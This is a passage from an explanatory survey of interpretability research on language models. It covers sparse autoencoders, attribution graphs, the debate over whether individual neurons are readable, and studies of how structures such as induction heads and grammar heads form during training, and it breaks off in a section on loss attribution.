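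Doubts about SAEs grew over the next year, including about how much of the model they capture. To test this, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

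Papers often reported this damage in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deleting the activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 2.4. The SAE has recovered 95 per cent of the lost performance, but a rise from 2 to 2.4 can cancel the gains from a great deal of training. In reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao agreed that such percentages are misleadingly large. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed in general but thought it hard to find the right scaling curve for converting loss into equivalent computation.

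SAEs also produce different sets of features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, with only the random starting values changed, shared about 30 per cent of their features. If SAEs simply uncovered features that already existed in the model, most of them should have appeared each time. A larger SAE may also split a single feature into several narrower ones, and the method does not show which version the model uses.

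Descriptions of features can also be unreliable. A feature may appear to mark words that begin with a certain letter, but fail to activate on some of them because a more specific feature activates instead. A person who reads only the examples that activate the feature most strongly would miss these exceptions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the deeper assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

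Practical comparisons weakened the case for SAEs the most. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tests how well methods detect concepts and steer a model's output. SAEs did worse on it than even simple baselines, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes from Stanford. In Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent, probes that read SAE features also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes that read the activations directly. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

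Work on SAEs has continued despite the disappointing comparisons. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers can browse and test interpretability tools, offers SAEs for recent models from Google, Alibaba and others. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, reported in October 2025 that it had worked with the Japanese company Rakuten to deploy probes on SAE features that detect personal information. Those comparisons mostly involve tasks where people know in advance what to look for. SAEs are still useful when people don't know, because a probe can't find a concept that nobody has labelled.

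### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In two circuit-tracing papers from March 2025, Anthropic tried to show the intermediate steps with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt.

The researchers first trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use an MLP's input to predict what the MLP will add to the residual stream, so they can replace it. The researchers then ran a prompt, fixed the attention patterns at their values from that run, and added a correction wherever the transcoders' output differed from that of the original MLPs. With the attention patterns and corrections held fixed, each feature's influence on a later one is its activation times a constant weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. These contributions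 add up, so the researchers could trace an output back through the features, remove the weak links and group features with similar meanings.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The model had chosen a likely ending in advance and built the line towards it, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

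The intervention is important because the graph describes a modified copy of the model, which might work differently from the original. The researchers reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that such mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's behaviour works in similarly readable ways. Even a short prompt could take hours of human work. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

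### Networks trained to be easier to read

OpenAI has tried changing the network rather than the tools for analysing it. In a 2025 paper, its researchers trained small transformers with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then deleted every part that a given task did not need and examined the rest.

One task was to end a piece of text in Python, a programming language, with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found one neuron that responded to quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double marks. An attention component then copied the type to the end of the text. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks at comparable performance.

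These sparse networks were far less efficient than ordinary ones, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Large commercial models have thousands of times as many. Neuronpedia hosts the sparse models, so outsiders can check the circuits. However, an ordinary network may perform the same task differently.

### Who studies which models

In late 2026 the main programmes differ in both methods and aims.

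| Group | Main work on finished models | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SAEs, attribution graphs and interventions, often on its own Claude models | Uses probes as guardrails; its fellows have returned to single neurons |
| OpenAI | Sparse networks with small circuits | Its sparse models are open to outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Open SAEs for its Gemma models; probes | Favours methods that prove useful on practical tasks |
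| Goodfire | Tools for language models and for scientific models | Studies neurons directly; also uses probes to influence training |
| Universities and independent researchers | Benchmarks, open tools and studies of public models | Test the companies' methods on models anyone can download |

In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had become less hopeful about reverse-engineering whole networks. They proposed choosing problems for their practical importance and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. Such tests expose tools that produce attractive explanations but don't help with the task. However, they favour questions that researchers can already measure, and basic research may take years to show its value. Goodfire aims to steer what a model learns during training, as it describes in its *intentional design* essay.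 The company has also examined models of DNA and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

Only Anthropic's staff and people it authorises can examine Claude's internals. Outsiders can't repeat the rhyme experiment on the same model, but they can use the method on others, and Neuronpedia offers transcoders for this. Most outside researchers study models whose parameters are public, such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Their findings are therefore about models that companies choose to release, which may differ from the ones most people use. Even people close to the companies often study open models. Shone and Dunlap did so, and Goodfire's recent work on neurons relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

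Public parameters are of limited use to someone without the hardware to run them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads with US government funding, runs large open models for researchers elsewhere.

Academics can publish discouraging results more easily because they have no product to sell. The AxBench comparison, for example, came from a university. But Google DeepMind has also published its own negative results, and companies and universities write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by researchers from Goodfire, MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and several small research organisations, concluded that the field's methods needed conceptual as well as practical improvement.

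### Are neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons for bad reasons. He was disputing evidence he had helped to produce. He was an author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started a 2023 project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL to be interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

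He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. Cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle are both pointed. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. A later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

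Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

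His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". As training continues, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of things a neuron detects looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know how they are linked.

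Under recursive generalisation, a neuron's meanings should be related. Under superposition, knowing one meaning tells you almost nothing about the others, because the network combines concepts that rarely occur at the same time. Superposition also predicts that smaller networks will mix more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, all with architectural improvements from later years, and reports that the smaller ones had broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. With no change in size or training data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none.

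The most widely reported number comes from Cammarata's preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B. In recent models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He sorted poles by the jobs they appeared to do. About 90 per cent had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

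These shares depend on how the auditors counted. Cammarata lists the threshold for weak activations and what counts as one thing among the choices that change the result. For example, strong activations of a neuron for Donald Trump concern Trump, but weak ones also include MAGA hats and people around him. The auditing tool looked only at earlier text, so it mistakenly counted some activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Counting by poles also affects the shares, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

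The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore doesn't measure progress, since the models, tools and definitions all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance would typically shift the result by no more than about four percentage points, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could shift it much further.

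Nanda's main objection is that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then explains that they all come from Italy. An observer could have made up this satisfying explanation after seeing the list. To test it, researchers would have to predict what else makes the neuron fire and check those predictions on new examples.

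In November, Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported such tests on another Qwen model, in which a selector sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the 92.2 per cent of expert activations that were weakest on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. With the scaling exponent of 0.1 from the earlier example, training with about a quarter less computation would raise the loss by the same amount. This is far less damage than Bushnaq estimated for SAEs.

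They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron based on experiments. Using only this description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, so the description "Colorado" would pass this test even if the neuron also fired for every other US state.

The other two tests were harder. In one, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. In the other, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what neurons do when they fire strongly. They provide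 less evidence about weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. In one Llama model, a single neuron adds the name "John" in two very different contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In practical tests, single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

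In another reply, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that superposition is unlikely in these neurons, partly because interference would build up if it were everywhere. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, which carries information between all the layers. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while that information remains hard to interpret.

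Large models also need many neurons for each word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. Anyone explaining one answer has to account for all the active neurons, so a larger model may have more readable neurons and still take more work to understand.

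Nanda also worries that descriptions of individual neurons may miss what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but combined with another neuron it could contribute to a dangerous plan that neither description would suggest. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as more neurons are described, because each explanation limits the possible explanations for neighbouring neurons. He says it is highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. On the evidence so far, he has made a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but neither he nor Goodfire has yet shown that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a whole model.

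Part of Cammarata's argument is about how the network developed, which the finished parameters don't record. The neuron for "do it yourself" responds to three things, and a researcher with only the final model could list them all. But the list would be the same if the neuron had responded to the whole phrase first and the letters later, or if it had learned all three at once by chance. The final model also doesn't show which training examples caused the neuron to take on each new meaning, or whether doing so lowered the loss at the time. Cammarata could give the order because he had watched neurons develop during training.

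## What does a model's training history show that the finished model does not?

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, thinks interpretability researchers should work more like evolutionary biologists. People have a tailbone because their ancestors had tails, but a biologist who had never heard of evolution might invent a purpose for it. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Saphra argued that researchers who study only finished models risk the same mistake. She later adapted a famous line about evolution in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, saying that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", a standard method for training neural networks.

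A structure in a finished model may be useful, a leftover that helped only early in training, or a side effect that never helped. Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but when researchers prevented them from forming during training, the classifiers' performance improved.

Switching off part of a finished model doesn't always show what that part does. If a model gets worse at French without a certain neuron, the neuron may help to produce French, or its removal may upset other parts that interact with it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, describes how the second could happen. One part of the network might still produce a signal left over from earlier in training while another part cancels it. Removing only the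 first part would do damage, even though the network has no use for the signal.

Checkpoints can also help distinguish between explanations that fit the finished models. Saphra's colleagues trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the results fell into distinct groups that handled new examples differently. The runs might have settled on different solutions, or some might have been slower to reach the same one. The team found from earlier checkpoints that models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as training continued. Some others moved to the group that handled new examples better, so both explanations were partly right.

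Saphra's argument would fail if removing a structure from the finished model always gave the same result as preventing it from forming. Researchers could then use the easier test, removal, and ignore the training history. The argument would also weaken if structures and skills appeared in a different order in every training run, because the order in one run would then be poor evidence of which ones depend on others. Saphra accepts that some claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, do not require the training history, and that claims about causes require interventions.

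### Induction heads

Language models usually predict words late in a text better than words near the beginning, because they have more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, calls this in-context learning and measures it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If those losses were 2.6 and 3.0, the score would be −0.4, meaning the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

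Part of this ability comes from attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each draw different information from earlier tokens. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, a page later, the model reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so the first "Dursley" is marked "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that mark to locate "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next word. (Real models may split the name into several tokens.) The method works even on random sequences that were not in the training data, so it can't be a memorised list of common phrases.

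Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. During the same period, the in-context learning score improved sharply and a bump appeared in the loss curve. A finished model has both the heads and the ability to learn in context, but it does not show that they developed at the same time.

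Something else that changed when induction heads formed may have caused the improvement in in-context learning. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement shifted to match. They also switched off induction heads in small models, and much of the in-context learning disappeared. They considered the causal evidence strong for small models made only of attention layers, but for large models they had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

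Later experiments complicate this account even for small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports tests on several small public models. Switching off each model's strongest induction head made copying significantly worse in three of them, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies other heads that copy whole words by meaning and handle tasks such as translating single words. With the heads that copy individual tokens switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

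### Training a model with little reason to copy

To test whether copying leads to other kinds of in-context learning, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model that gained little from copying (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*). Their method, HAPAX, leaves the second token of an adjacent pair out of the loss if that pair has already appeared in the text. When "Mrs Dursley" appears a second time, "Dursley" is still in the model's input, but training does not reward the model for predicting it.

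Researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7 per cent of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 per cent. The choice of tokens, rather than their number, therefore caused the drop in copying.

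Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks meant to require more than copying. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". The HAPAX model averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal model 20.6 per cent. But in some tasks the right answer often appeared among the examples, so a model could copy it. When the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the right one, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1 per cent. On three tasks about whole sentences, the normal model's score fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent.

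The two models acquired these abilities at about the same time, even though the HAPAX model never went through the sudden change. This result weakens the idea that induction heads make in-context learning in general possible. It is consistent with what Olsson and colleagues measured, because their score compares losses at different positions in a text, and exact repetition dominates that comparison. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared.

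The main comparison used one random seed, though Şahin and colleagues ran two more seeds on different hardware and found similar trends in a larger pair of models. HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it, so a small amount of copying may be enough to help other abilities develop. A stricter version left out 52.5 per cent of tokens, including near-repetitions, and cut copying accuracy by 89 per cent. That model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, again using examples with different answers.

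Other researchers have studied when copying develops. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and proved that its training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the text length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compares three larger training runs with different minibatch sizes. All three models learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although by then they had been trained on very different amounts of text.

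### Grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "builds" and another to "ugly". Chen and colleagues measured how often such heads linked a word to its correct grammatical partner. To test the model's grammar, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model is right if it gives that sentence the higher score, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

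In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The specialised heads appeared at the start of this fall, and grammar scores began to rise sharply soon afterwards. To date such breakthroughs, Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest upward bend in each curve:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Here *f* is the score, *t* the training step and Δ a fixed number of steps. If a score went from 0.30 to 0.32 and then to 0.50 at equal intervals, the bend at the middle point would be 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. The formula selects the step with the largest value, so it gives a date even for a fairly smooth curve. A test that marks answers only right or wrong can also make gradual progress look sudden. However, Chen and colleagues still found breakthroughs when they used continuous scores.

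The order of events suggested that the model needed the specialised heads to learn grammar. But there was also evidence against this. Across models trained from different random seeds, those with more of this structure were not better at language. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss to control the structure during training:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

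The first term is the usual loss for hidden words. *D*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word *x*ᵢ, and γ is the largest attention weight between two linked words. A positive λ penalises attention between them and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks used to test the models after fine-tuning.

| Grammatical attention during training | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
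|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score and removed the clear breakthrough, which is much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That seems too strong, since the suppressed model still scored 67 per cent, well above chance, and must have learned some of the grammar in another way. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages attention to grammatical neighbours for any purpose, so it may have harmed the model in ways other than preventing the specialised heads. Promoting the structure throughout training did not improve the grammar score and made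 everything else worse.

Suppression also revealed a competing strategy. With the penalty on, the loss dropped early, at around 6,000 steps, as the model found some other way to use the surrounding words. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty before this drop, the grammatical heads formed as usual, and sometimes sooner. If they lifted it well afterwards, the heads never appeared suddenly. Lifting it during the drop gave the worst model on every measure. Suppressing the heads for 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than not suppressing them, but longer training erased the advantage. The finished BERT model contains only the winning strategy, so a researcher studying it would have no reason to suspect that there had been another.

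### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

An apparently sudden improvement can also result from slow changes earlier in training. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* recounts how researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. The network had memorised its training sums but failed on new ones. Then a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the run, and the network eventually began to get new sums right.

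Neel Nanda trained an even simpler network on this kind of problem and worked out its method. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On an ordinary clock, 11 is at 330 degrees and 2 is at 60 degrees. The total of 390 degrees is one full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

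Once Nanda and his colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. For example, they could keep only the circular part of the calculation and measure how well it performed alone. Such quantities, called progress measures, changed gradually in Nanda's network while its accuracy on new sums was still poor.

According to Nanda, the network memorises sums and develops a general method for solving them at the same time. Memorising is easier to learn but takes up more of the network's capacity, because every sum needs its own entry. Regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights, slowly favours the general method, which needs less capacity. Accuracy on new sums jumps only after the general method is in place and the memorised answers are gone. In an experiment at the University of Maryland that fits this account, researchers put wrong answers into the training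 data. The network first memorised them, but after grokking it gave the correct answers even to those sums.

A progress measure of this kind works only if somebody has already found the mechanism, and the mechanism can differ between runs. An MIT team trained many networks on modular addition and found that some used a different method, which they named "pizza" because it bisects the angle between two slices. Only about 40 per cent of the algorithms they found were versions of the clock or the pizza, and they could not decipher the rest. These networks are also extremely small. Nobody has shown that skills that appear suddenly in large language models usually build up in the same hidden way.

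### Dating features

Researchers would like to follow a model's features through training without having to work out each mechanism by hand. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on every checkpoint doesn't solve this, because each one gives a new list of features and there is no sure way to match them. A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints together:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W^{\theta}_{e}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W^{\theta}_{d}\,f(x)+b^{\theta}_{d}$$

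Here *a*^θ(*x*) is the activations of checkpoint θ on token *x*, and σ sets most features to zero. All the checkpoints share the feature values *f*, but each has its own matrix, *W*_d^θ, for turning them back into activations. The length of a feature's column vector in that matrix measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the length is near zero at step 512 and large at step 2,000, the feature formed between those steps.

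*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. Some features existed in the random starting network, weakened around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that responded to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

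Before most features formed, the loss had already fallen close to the lowest value a model could reach by knowing only how often words and pairs of adjacent words occur. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature phase. Within the feature phase, more complex features had a modest tendency to peak later. In a sample of 100 features, the correlation between when a feature peaked and a language model's rating of its complexity was 0.31, so timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

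They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features was enough to disrupt the model's choice between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns developed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" developed later. Different features contributed most at different times, so training kept replacing parts of the model's method.

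A crosscoder matches features by when they activate, which may not be enough to make them the same feature. Most features pointed in almost unrelated directions before and after training step 1,000. The crosscoder still represents the two directions as one feature, even though the rest of the network would have to process them differently.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion parameters. The researchers estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb at each checkpoint, then expressed these effects as shares of the feature's total across the checkpoints compared. In a Pythia model, a feature for the word piece "man" had 52 per cent of its effect after 1 billion tokens of training, 1 per cent after 4 billion and 46 per cent at the end. Studying only the finished model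 would have shown that the feature was useful, but not that its effect had almost disappeared earlier in training.

Bayazit and colleagues also examined OLMo, another public model. Its grammar accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. They see their method as complementary to POLCA, which uses the losses of individual data points to look for when a concept emerges.

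### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the parameters can move before the loss rises. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the loss rises as *w*² when the parameter moves a distance *w* from its best value. The range of values that keeps this rise below ε has a width of 2√ε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the range 10 times narrower. If the loss rises as *w*⁴ instead, it is flatter near its minimum, and the range becomes only about 3.2 times narrower.

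With many parameters, the range becomes a volume, *V*. For small ε it follows

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where *c* and *m* are constants and λ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for the *w*² valley and ¼ for the *w*⁴ valley (*m* is 1 in both). Two parameters that each behave like *w*² give a coefficient of 1, but if one of them has no effect on the loss, the coefficient stays at ½. It therefore works as a rough measure of how many parameters the loss really constrains. Curvature can't make all these distinctions, because it is zero at the bottom of a *w*⁴ valley, just as it is for a parameter with no effect.

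Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start at a checkpoint, *w**, and take many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise and a pull back towards *w**. They then average the loss at the points they visit:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

Here ℓₙ is the loss on *n* examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. In the *w*² valley, if the pull is negligible, the loss rises by 1/(2*n*β) on average, so the estimate is ½, which is correct. Researchers have to judge how strong to make the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the coefficient, explains that the sampling should cover the valley around the checkpoint without reaching neighbouring valleys.

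In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They treated each point where the estimate briefly levelled off as a boundary between stages, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
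|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. In the third stage the coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler while building part of the circuit. The deep linear networks that have been solved only become more complex as they learn, so the theory of those networks does not explain the fall.

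The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimates were still stable if the pull was strong enough, and that other random seeds gave similar stages. They show that the stages coincide with changes in the model, but leave establishing a causal connection to future work. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces versions of the coefficient for parts of a network, which could show where a change is taking place.

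### Public checkpoints and closed runs

Few researchers can afford to train a billion-parameter model just to watch it develop, so much of this work depends on public checkpoints. Pythia is especially useful because it includes models of many sizes trained in nearly the same way. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with other public models trained from several random seeds. Researchers also build on each other's measurements. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) provides crosscoders for three Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each covering 32 checkpoints.

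The spacing of the checkpoints limits what anyone can find. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B: one at the start, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Ge and colleagues found that most features begin to form around step 1,000. There is a checkpoint at that step, but its neighbours are at steps 512 and 2,000, so two changes a few hundred steps apart could look simultaneous, with no way to tell from the checkpoints which came first.

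Pythia's checkpoints also do not include the gradients. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore uses the difference between two checkpoints in place of the updates between them. This gives only the net movement, so a parameter that rises by 3 units and then falls by 2 shows a difference of 1. The difference also doesn't show whether each movement raised or lowered the loss.

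Companies that sell language models rarely share even this much, and Saphra told Quanta Magazine that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Researchers need more than one run to tell a typical event from an accident of the random start. Many runs also let them check whether a structure and a behaviour vary together, which is stronger evidence of a link than one model can provide. Outsiders also can't repeat the HAPAX or BERT experiments on a commercial model, because those require control of the training. So they can't check whether the most widely used models develop in the same way as Pythia.

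Even with complete records, researchers have to know what to look for. The studies of copying, grammar and modular addition each began with a skill chosen in advance and a test for it, so they would have missed any other skill that appeared. A crosscoder can find features that researchers did not specify in advance, but Bayazit and colleagues used grammar scores to help choose their checkpoints, then examined the ten features that mattered most for grammar at each one. The local learning coefficient requires no chosen skill, but it shows only that something has changed, and Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large changes. They still had to test possible explanations one by one, and they found none for the last stage of their language model's training.

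## How can a change in loss be divided among a network's parameters?

Loss attribution is any method that divides a change in the loss among causes. Unlike the local learning coefficient, it can show which parameters made a network better. Loss change allocation (LCA), which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each parameter a share of the change in training loss at each step. A network with a million parameters trained for a thousand steps has a billion shares, which researchers can add up by neuron, by layer or over time.

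### Slope times movement

In the one-parameter model, multiplying the starting slope by the distance moved gave the wrong change in loss, because the slope changed along the way. The remedy is to cut the movement into tiny pieces, multiply each piece by the slope at that point, and add up the results, which is what an integral does. When many parameters move at once, each tiny piece changes the loss by a sum of such products, one per parameter:

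$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t)=\int\nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta=\sum_i\int\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\theta_i$$

The first equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The second writes out the dot product as a sum over the parameters, and the term for parameter *i* is that parameter's share of the change. The simplest way to estimate it is to use only the gradient at the start of the step:

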